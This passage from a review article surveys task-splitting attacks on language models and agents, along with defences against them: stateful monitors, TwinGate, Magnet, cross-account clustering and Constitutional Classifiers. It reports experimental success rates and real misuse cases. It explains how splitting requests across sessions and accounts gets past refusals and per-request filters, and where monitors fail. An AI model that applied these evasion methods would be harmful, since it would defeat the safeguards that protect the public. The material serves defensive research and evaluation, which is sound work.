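Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to one in privacy research. Removing names from a dataset often failed to protect the people in it, because others could identify them by combining it with other data. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to published results that no one person's data affects them much. The comparison is more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it, because small errors that leave an average useful to a statistician may stop a computer program from running.

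### Safe models in combination

People who split a task can get the pieces from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model with good safeguards will help with the hard part, and a weak model that seldom refuses can do the easy part.

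One test used 300 tasks that each asked for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, completed none alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open model, usually complied but was not capable enough, and completed 2.0%. Together, the two models completed 42.7%. When Llama split the tasks and did all the pieces itself, it completed only 3.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from Opus's skill.

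That pair showed the largest gain, 40 percentage points. Mistral 7B, another open model, completed 24.3% of the tasks alone and 49.7% with help from Opus. The exact rates are uncertain because Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a 40-point gain.

Opus did not write any harmful code in these combinations, so a test of Opus alone would have given it a perfect score. But what people can do with its answers depends on which other models they can use, and those change after Opus is released. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because a new model from another company could do the part it refuses.

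### How much the strong model adds

Glukhov and colleagues tested fragmentation on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, all of which a safety filter had flagged. A small model sent related questions to a larger one and used the replies to choose an answer. This method extracted more information than PAIR, a common automated jailbreak method, and triggered the filters less often.

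Those questions came from WMDP, a collection meant as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and may have been too mild for that purpose. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. An attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer whole. Splitting also reduced accuracy on these questions, which suggests that it helps an attacker by avoiding refusals, not by making the problem easier to solve.

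Brown and colleagues built a harder test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then applied three filters:

- Three strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates.
- Safety-trained Claude models had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts, which left 50 biology questions.

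These counts are from the main text. The appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 candidates in all, so about 1% or a little less survived.

The aim was to measure misuse uplift, the extra success that a strong model gives someone who already has a weak, willing one. For a set of tasks $T$, it is

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the success rate of an attack that uses the strong model and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the rate when the weak model answers alone. The weak model in the main experiment was Qwen2.5 7B, which split the questions and put the answers together. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Fragmentation 2" is a version of the attack that Brown and colleagues improved, and the last column gives the best of the four jailbreak methods they tried on each model.

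| Strong model | Asked directly | Fragmentation 1 | Fragmentation 2 | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 18.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |

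GPT-5 is the most informative case. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that Claude models refused, so Claude's low scores on direct requests are partly a result of that selection. GPT-5 was not used to choose the questions, and it still refused nearly all of them. It also resisted jailbreaks far better than the older models did, yet fragmentation worked on it about as well as on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If this pattern holds, fragmentation will matter more as developers get better at stopping ordinary jailbreaks.

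The increase from 1.3% to 45.3% greatly overstates the uplift. GPT-5 scored so low when asked directly because refusals counted as wrong answers. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and Brown and colleagues describe the weak model as close to guessing. Against that 25% baseline, GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points with the first version of the attack and 26 with the second. In a control experiment, Qwen scored 28% to 33% when it split the questions and answered all the pieces itself, which would make GPT-5's contribution smaller still.

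Uplift also depends on which open model the attacker has. Qwen3 235B, a much stronger open model, got 73% of the questions right both alone and with help from GPT-5. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, from 34% to 71%, largely because it refused many of the questions when asked directly. Qwen3's high score isn't surprising, since a Qwen3 model was one of the three that had to agree on the answers. But open models have improved greatly since 2025, so questions at this level would probably show less uplift today, and a current test would need harder ones.

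Multiple-choice questions are also a limited measure of danger. The options give clues about what to look up, and picking the right one is much easier than carrying out a plan. No expert confirmed the answers, so a mistake shared by the three strong models would count as correct. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points as an estimate of performance on similar questions, which is more than the two or three points of run-to-run variation that Brown and colleagues report. Fragmentation helped less on another 15 questions they made about computer security, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

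### What the pieces still reveal

The biology pieces didn't look entirely innocent. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, and they refused or failed to answer the rest. The attack still worked fairly often using the pieces they did answer.

A filter that checks each request separately is worse at detecting pieces of a split task than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, prompts made from the refused questions and similar prompts made from WMDP questions. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on pieces. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. That test was generous, because a real service would not have examples from every attacker.

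### Agents that carry out the pieces

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide newer evidence from agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful office-computing tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. They designed the tasks to be divisible, and a language model then split each one into three to nine pieces, six on average.

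The researchers gave seven models each task both whole and in pieces. Between pieces, they cleared the conversation, as if each request came from a different account, but kept the agent's changes to the computer. They counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any piece, and as a success only if every required change had taken place.

Six of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on split ones. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

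If the agents decided on each piece independently, refusing 5.5% to 16.6% of six-piece tasks would mean refusing only about 1% to 3% of the pieces. Three safety classifiers flagged a similar share, around 3%. The agents therefore seem to have judged the pieces much as the classifiers did, and the pieces contained little to object to. The biology pieces were different, perhaps because models are more cautious about biology than about editing a spreadsheet.

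When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent couldn't do the work. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of the failures, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Agents' skills are improving quickly, so defenders can't count on agents remaining unable to do the work.

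DecompBench's evidence that attackers need a strong model is weaker than its evidence that agents refuse pieces less often than whole tasks. The researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and it completed none of them. They did not give it the pieces, so it is unknown how far a weak, willing model would have got with the same split. Qwen3-Coder's 32.0% suggests that an open model can do a fair amount without help.

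Some of the effect also comes from disguise, because the model that split the tasks was told to keep incriminating details out of any single request. The tasks are all in English, nearly half concern audit tampering or financial crime, and the largest models were run only once each. These limits make the exact rates uncertain, but refusals fell so much, and so consistently across all eight categories, that the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

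### Splitting in real use

People also split tasks outside experiments, and not always to deceive a model. Brown and colleagues mention the man who set off an explosive device in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT a series of factual questions, but never directly how to build a bomb. He may have been avoiding a refusal, or just looking things up as he needed them, as most people do when they plan a project. A model that sees one question at a time has the same problem either way.

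Other cases were clearly deliberate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. It split the attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and withheld their purpose. It also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, so the case doesn't show how well splitting would have worked alone.

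Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the work.

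Another case looks much more like the example of A, B and C. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence companies. Anthropic says such activity is hard to detect because the requests, mostly for ordinary commercial paperwork, seem "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and a filter could have caught those briefings without seeing the other requests.

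Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, provides evidence from outside the AI companies. Its researchers collected records of prompts that AI programs had left on the computers of suspected criminals and other hackers, and found that splitting risky work across several sessions and files was an effective way past the safeguards. The most developed example was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins from start to finish without human help. It divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

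Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* treats splitting as the main finding, but the Talos researchers give at least as much weight to a simpler method. One of the most common ways to get help was to claim to own the equipment under attack, and models often accepted this without proof. When a model did object, at least one person switched to a model without safeguards.

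None of these reports includes a success rate. Talos found only people who carelessly left their records behind, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse. Someone who splits a task well and uses several accounts is unlikely to appear in either collection. Talos could reconstruct the projects it found because the prompts from many sessions were still together on one computer, but a filter that checks requests one at a time never examines them together.

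## Judging requests together across conversations and accounts

A stateful monitor is a defence that judges a request together with earlier ones. It needs a rule for deciding which requests belong together. It can reread a single conversation, keep a record for each account, or search all the traffic a service receives. A wider search takes in more pieces of a split task, but also more requests from people who have nothing to do with it.

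### One growing conversation

The simplest stateful monitor is a language model that rereads the whole conversation after each new message and judges the requests together. A common test for this design is DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful jobs for AI agents, split into innocent-looking requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful jobs from it, each with three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. Google's Gemma 4 26B acted as the agent and simulated its tools, and the monitor gave each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

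With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, the monitor caught 95.6% of the harmful ones. A second version, which saw the same text but judged only the agent's latest action, caught 94.3%. A monitor that judged the latest action without seeing the earlier messages caught 78.4%, so seeing them added about 16 percentage points.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a large service. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were split attacks, the monitor would catch about 956 of them and flag up to 99,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Everyday chats might trigger fewer false alarms than the multi-step jobs in the test, but the rate would have to be much lower.

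A flag also has to come at the right time. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful conversation, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that achieved the harmful aim. The first flag from the monitor that judged the requests together fell inside this window only 16.6% of the time, and the best design they tested reached 49.5%. Nearly all the other flags were early. This measure is rather strict, because the monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed, which most operators would welcome. Other early flags were for preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

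The monitors also often flagged conversations in which the agent had refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. For most of the models they tried as monitors, even the versions that judged only the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. An operator would have to review many conversations in which the refusal had held.

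A monitor of this kind loses its evidence when the user opens a new conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much that helps an attacker in 1,080 runs across nine models and two harmful projects. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when a single message contained all the pieces, 26.0% when the pieces came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own conversation. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

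### A record for each user

If a service can tie requests to an account, it can keep a record across conversations. Rereading everything a person has asked would be slow and expensive, and rereading only the latest requests would miss important earlier ones once enough harmless ones followed. The main design choice is therefore what to keep in the record.

Brown and colleagues, who introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, tested a defense that tracks each user's history. A safety classifier scored every prompt, and the system stored each user's 30 most suspicious ones. A language model then read these, most suspicious first, and decided whether the user was misusing the service. If so, the service denied that user's later requests. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the detection score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score for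 the version of Llama Guard they had trained on the attacks rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Keeping a record of the worst prompts made the monitor much less sensitive to dilution. When it was set to catch 90% of the attacks, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct, whether harmful prompts made up one in ten or one in 4,000. Over the same range, the share of correct flags from a classifier that judged each prompt alone fell from 15.6% to almost zero. Most of the monitor's flags were still false, however. The paper also lists false-positive rates, but these are the share of flags that were false, not the share of honest users flagged, so the number of honest users the monitor would flag is unknown.

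Magnet keeps a list of what each user has obtained, instead of their most suspicious words. Experts first divide each harmful project into the capabilities it requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks which of these capabilities it contains, giving a row of ones and zeros $v_j$ for session $j$. The user's inventory is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

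where the symbol $\lor$ means that an entry becomes 1 if it is 1 in any session. An inventory for the fake restaurant review might have four entries: what diners usually mention, a description of a dish, a friendly line about the staff and an invented customer's name. Someone who collects the first three in separate sessions has 75% of the project. Magnet flags a user whose inventory reaches a set fraction of any project. Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, and repeating a request makes no difference.

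Isak and Dressman argue that output is better evidence than stated intent, because a person can give any reason for a request, but the resulting login page or paragraph can be inspected. In their test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.0%, so about 95% of its flags were correct.

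The case for an inventory over a simpler record is weaker. A detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together caught 72.0% of attacks, three points fewer than the inventory, which is a difference of about five attacks in a balanced set of 336 scenarios. Isak and Dressman also flooded the record with copies of one session. At 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the simpler detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. These figures are noisy, though, since at 15 copies the simpler detector was ahead by 71% to 62%.

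Magnet can find only projects that an expert has already broken down, and the test covered two of them. The harmless half of the test was also easy, because it was made up of ordinary chats and failed attacks. It probably included few honest people who needed the same components, such as the owner working on a restaurant's website. Entries never disappear from an inventory, so someone who uses the service for years for varied work can only get closer to being flagged. An attacker with two accounts, however, has two inventories, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker has only one account.

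### Looking for clusters across accounts

A monitor has to compare requests across accounts to find a task that someone has split among them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test detection. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard computer-security exercises alone, but solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only a narrow task. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that judged each agent's conversation separately caught this attack about 20% of the time, although it caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation.

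Their new monitor first uses an ordinary monitor to give each request a suspicion score. An encoder then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, which the system uses to place the request in the most similar existing cluster or, if none is similar enough, to start a new one. The system calls a language model only if the request itself looks fairly suspicious or the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious entries. The model reads those entries together and decides whether to allow the request. Comparing a request with a summary of each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so about 99% of requests are barely delayed.

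In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged conversations separately. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. In one example, Brown and colleagues mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones, but a real service would have far more harmless traffic for each attack.

Two months of attempts to break the monitor showed that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts. This could help keep a request refused when it is reworded. Each variant may look only slightly suspicious, but twenty variants from the same person form a cluster that is easier to detect.

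### TwinGate and image stay-down

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It assumes that a service receives one long stream of anonymous requests, with the pieces of many tasks mixed together, and has to find related pieces from their text alone. An ordinary encoder isn't enough, because two pieces of the same task may be about quite different subjects. TwinGate therefore has a second encoder, which learns to place requests with the same harmful aim close together.

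Sun and colleagues trained it on examples from a collection of 8,681 harmful aims, which three language models had split into pieces. For a piece $i$ with the list of numbers $z_i$, training reduces

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}},$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other requests in the training batch with the same harmful aim, the sum over $j$ covers everything else in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly close neighbours count. The loss falls as $z_i$ moves towards the requests in $P(i)$ and away from the rest. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over $j$, so training pushes harmful pieces away from them but never draws harmless requests together.

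When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses the ordinary encoder to look for a near-repeat in its history. If it finds one, it gives the new request the same decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the earlier request with the most similar aim, and blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It then stores both lists of numbers and the decision.

In a test on aims that were not in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful tasks, and it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of the harmless requests. A monitor that reread a fixed window of recent traffic wrongly blocked more than 10% of the harmless requests. But blocking one piece does not always stop a task, and the first piece normally gets through because there is nothing earlier to match it with. In one version of the test, the first block came on average at request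 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against attackers who adapted to it. Attacks succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. The rate with TwinGate rose to 16% when the attacker reworded the pieces and 18% when the attacker had a full copy of the system. Failed attempts helped the defence, since each one added another entry for later pieces to match.

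This is the closest counterpart to image stay-down among these designs. Both systems turn an item into a list of numbers, compare it with a stored collection and accept a match within a threshold, and neither needs the sender's identity. The two fields also share some tools, such as perceptual hashing. Brown and colleagues mention PIHA, an earlier defence for image classifiers that uses perceptual hashes to detect when someone repeatedly sends slightly altered versions of a picture to probe the system.

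When TwinGate has refused a request, it also refuses slightly reworded versions, much as a hash list of photographs catches a trimmed copy. It repeats its mistakes in the same way, so if it wrongly blocks a harmless question, it will block anyone who asks it in nearly the same words, and if it lets a harmful piece through, it will let through close copies too.

A match in TwinGate means something different from a match against a hash list. A hash list contains pictures that somebody has judged and banned, so a match shows that one of them has probably reappeared. TwinGate stores every request, including harmless ones. Its second step blocks a request for resembling an earlier one, which the system may have allowed, because a model predicts that both serve the same harmful aim. That prediction can also be wrong about the person's aim even when it is right about the subject.

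Storing every request also takes a lot of memory. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million requests. A service receiving 1,000 requests a second would fill it in 100 minutes. When the store is full, TwinGate merges similar entries. Detection remained good when the store had room for a quarter of the traffic but became noticeably worse when it had room for only 15%.

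### When honest users want the same pieces

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on every defence based on requests alone, including TwinGate, which has the same lead author. Suppose three accounts that the service can't link ask for A, B and C. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. The service's log is identical in both cases, so any rule that works from the log has to make the same decisions in both. A more capable model doesn't help, because it would still have the same log in both cases.

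The researchers also calculate what stopping such a task costs. They give the service perfect knowledge of which piece each request would supply and allow the attacker one attempt at each. The cheapest way to stop a task is to withhold the piece that the fewest harmless users want, but the service must refuse all of those users because it can't pick out the attacker. Let $d_h$ be the number of harmless requests for that piece in task $h$, and let $D$ be the total of these numbers over all the tasks. If the service is willing to block $B$ harmless requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

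$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

In the earlier example, where only 50 honest people wanted C, halving the attack success rate would mean refusing 25 of them on average, and stopping every attempt would mean refusing all 50.

To compare real defences with this ideal, Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that models refused as a whole but answered in pieces. The tasks needed 365 pieces of working code in total. The researchers matched these with 11,393 requests that each asked for the same functionality as one of the pieces, but in a harmless setting. They ran the code from the answers to check that it passed the same tests. A defence therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising that a request concerned a risky kind of program.

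A defence passed only if it reduced attacks while blocking no more than 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ordinary traffic. The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They set each policy's threshold on separate tasks, which is why some exceeded the limits. The table shows first-attempt results, in per cent, on tasks from the main collection and on tasks from families new to all the defences.

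| Policy | Attack success, main tasks | Matched harmless requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, an open safety classifier | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering across accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
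| Running summary of earlier requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Language model with task descriptions | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Record of capabilities, judged by a model | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Record of capabilities, by nearest match | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact record of capabilities, all users together | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

None of the ten policies was adequate. The best policy within both limits on the main tasks was the running summary, which still let through 97.6% of the attacks. The last policy had an exact list of which request supplies which piece, which no real service has. It stopped every attack, but in doing so it refused more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each account instead, an attacker using new accounts always succeeded.

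Poor understanding of the requests was only part of the problem. Five of the eight scoring methods were very good at telling requests for the listed pieces from ordinary traffic, but they couldn't tell an attacker's request for a piece from a harmless one. Several had seemed able to at first, but they were responding to an introductory text that all the matched harmless requests shared. When Sun and colleagues deleted it, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

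TwinGate did much worse in this retest than in its own test. Settings that kept it within the 1% limit for matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. The retest used different tasks and traffic, and TwinGate's public version cut off long inputs, so a repaired version might do better. But an operator could not rely on a false-alarm rate that rises from 0.2% to more than 40% when the traffic changes.

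Attacks are easier to stop when the harmless users who want a piece keep returning under accounts that the service recognises, while the attacker uses new ones. An ideal service could then stop every first attempt by blocking about 0.8% of the matched harmless requests. If people could try again, attack success under the 1% limit would rise to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. In the experiments, attackers who adapted based on which requests got through typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who did not.

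Defences also worked better when few honest users asked for the same pieces as attackers. The running summary held attack success on the new families to 39.8% at the first attempt when each attack request had one matched harmless request, but attack success rose to 84.2% by the fifth. With nearly twelve harmless requests for each attack request, no policy within the limits kept attack success below 99%.

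The practical importance of the result depends on how common such honest requests are. If $\pi$ is the share of harmless requests that ask for one of the listed pieces, $m$ the share of those that the service blocks and $b$ the share of other harmless requests that it blocks, the overall rate of wrongful blocks is

$$\pi m + (1-\pi)b.$$

The exact record blocked 22.3% of the matched requests and none of the ordinary ones. If one harmless request in a hundred asked for a listed piece, it would block only 0.22% of harmless requests overall. Some services might accept that, but the refusals would all fall on people whose normal work overlaps with the harmful tasks. Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of $\pi$. The test tasks are synthetic, and language models wrote the matched requests, so the percentages in the table are not a forecast for a real service.

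### Detecting accounts that work together

A service could try to detect coordination between accounts instead of harm in their requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies this for a different misuse, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and trains a copy on them. Khilar asks what a provider can learn from the queries when payment and network data have failed to link the accounts.

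Ordinary users also act together. Students at one school ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks, some harmless group behaves exactly as the attacker's accounts would. A monitor has to treat the two alike, so if it may raise a false alarm in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, its chance of detecting the attacker is at most

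$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If false alarms are limited to 1% of weeks and such a group is present in 20% of weeks, the monitor can catch the attacker at most 5% of the time.

Many campaigns are less well disguised. Khilar tested monitors on 17 weeks of real chatbot conversations with simulated campaigns added. The most robust monitor caught undisguised campaigns in every week, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that examined each account separately had caught almost none in earlier tests. But when the most robust monitor was tested, the attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable when that share was 2.5% or less. Harmless groups running a standard mathematics test from several accounts also set off one monitor about 80% of the time, as often as real copying did.

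A single harmful task split into several requests should be harder to detect this way, because it may need fewer than ten requests in total, whereas the simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week from 50 accounts. Khilar also found that a little outside information greatly improves detection. When given 30% of the accounts in a known type of campaign, the method found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, but this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set the threshold accordingly.

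### What it costs to link requests to people

Outside information could come from identity checks, payment cards, devices or network addresses. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes accounts has to pass each check again and may leave other traces. They suggest model providers could borrow the customer checks banks use. These measures make extra accounts harder to open, but not impossible. Khilar cites a 2026 report in which Anthropic described copying through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

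Linking accounts on weak evidence can also do harm. Everyone in a school or office may share one network address, and a monitor that treats them as a single person will combine requests from different people. If three of them each ask for a different part of a harmful task, the combined record will look like an attempt at the whole task, even though nobody was making one.

Under trusted access, the service gives sensitive help only to people who have shown who they are and why they need it, such as staff at a security company. If 45 of the 50 honest people who want C go through this process, the service can refuse C to everyone else and turn away only five honest people. Those turned away can't or won't prove their need, and might include students, independent researchers and people in countries where the right documents are hard to get. A verified person can also misuse the access or pass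 the answers on.

A provider can also test whether accounts are linked by interfering with their traffic. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and watching whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams that switched to a backup account. The test took about three months and gave honest customers in the group worse service.

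All these methods require a provider to know more about its users. A monitor that compares requests over months needs a lasting record of what people asked, including questions about their health, work or marriage, and almost all of them have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a form of surveillance and caution against using theirs to control real traffic yet. TwinGate reduces the risk by leaving out account names, but it still needs a store of everyone's requests, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping this store indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles.

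Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. These could let people prove that they have only one account without giving their name. But the service would still have to link everything a credential holder asks, and a long list of someone's questions can be enough to identify them.

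## Wider filters and the harmless requests they block

A developer can block more versions of a forbidden request without keeping any record of what people ask. One way is to train a safety classifier on many wordings and translations of each forbidden request. Another is to lower the classifier's threshold, the score at which it blocks a request, so that it also blocks versions that weren't in its training data.

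Lowering a classifier's threshold can block many more harmless requests than training it on more variants does, as an invented example shows. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 0, the many versions of one forbidden request have an average of 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2, the classifier blocks 84% of the forbidden versions and 2.3% of the harmless requests. To block 99% of the forbidden versions, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.67, which blocks 25% of the harmless requests. But if training on more variants halves the standard deviation of the forbidden scores, a threshold of 1.84 blocks 99% of the forbidden versions and only 3.3% of the harmless requests.

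### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters. The training starts from a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, separate from *Claude's Constitution*. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

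A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Software paraphrases these, translates them and rewrites them with known jailbreak techniques, sometimes combining several changes, while keeping the meaning. Another step generates new attacks automatically. The developers also add a large amount of harmless text, and they found that specifying the permitted categories was essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

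One classifier reads the request. A second reads the answer while the model is writing it, and after each token, a word or piece of a word, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. Training reduces

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The term $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which stabilises the training. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer at that point, so a user may see a reply break off in the middle.

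Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that the roughly 183 people who actively took part spent more than 3,000 hours on it in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

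That version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

The best attempts mostly used milder paraphrases of the questions and very long answers, which scored well with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues believe the grader greatly overrated the usefulness of many of these answers. In some of the apparent failures, then, the rewording had probably changed the request. One report seemed to succeed completely because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

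The researchers then ran a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of defences. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, a low figure probably because the attackers had altered the questions so much. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

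A second version covered only chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content and more kinds of rewording in its training data. In automated tests with jailbreaks that were not in that data, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to less than 5% with them. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

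Sharma and colleagues also measured how many attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. Larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more attacks, and training on more kinds of rewording generally helped too. A developer can therefore use training to make refusals somewhat more consistent without refusing more harmless requests.

### Reading the answer together with the request

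*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further tests exposed two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers fragmented a request within a single message, scattering the pieces through a longer harmless text. Others got the model to answer in disguised language that a filter could not interpret without seeing the request. Both methods made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

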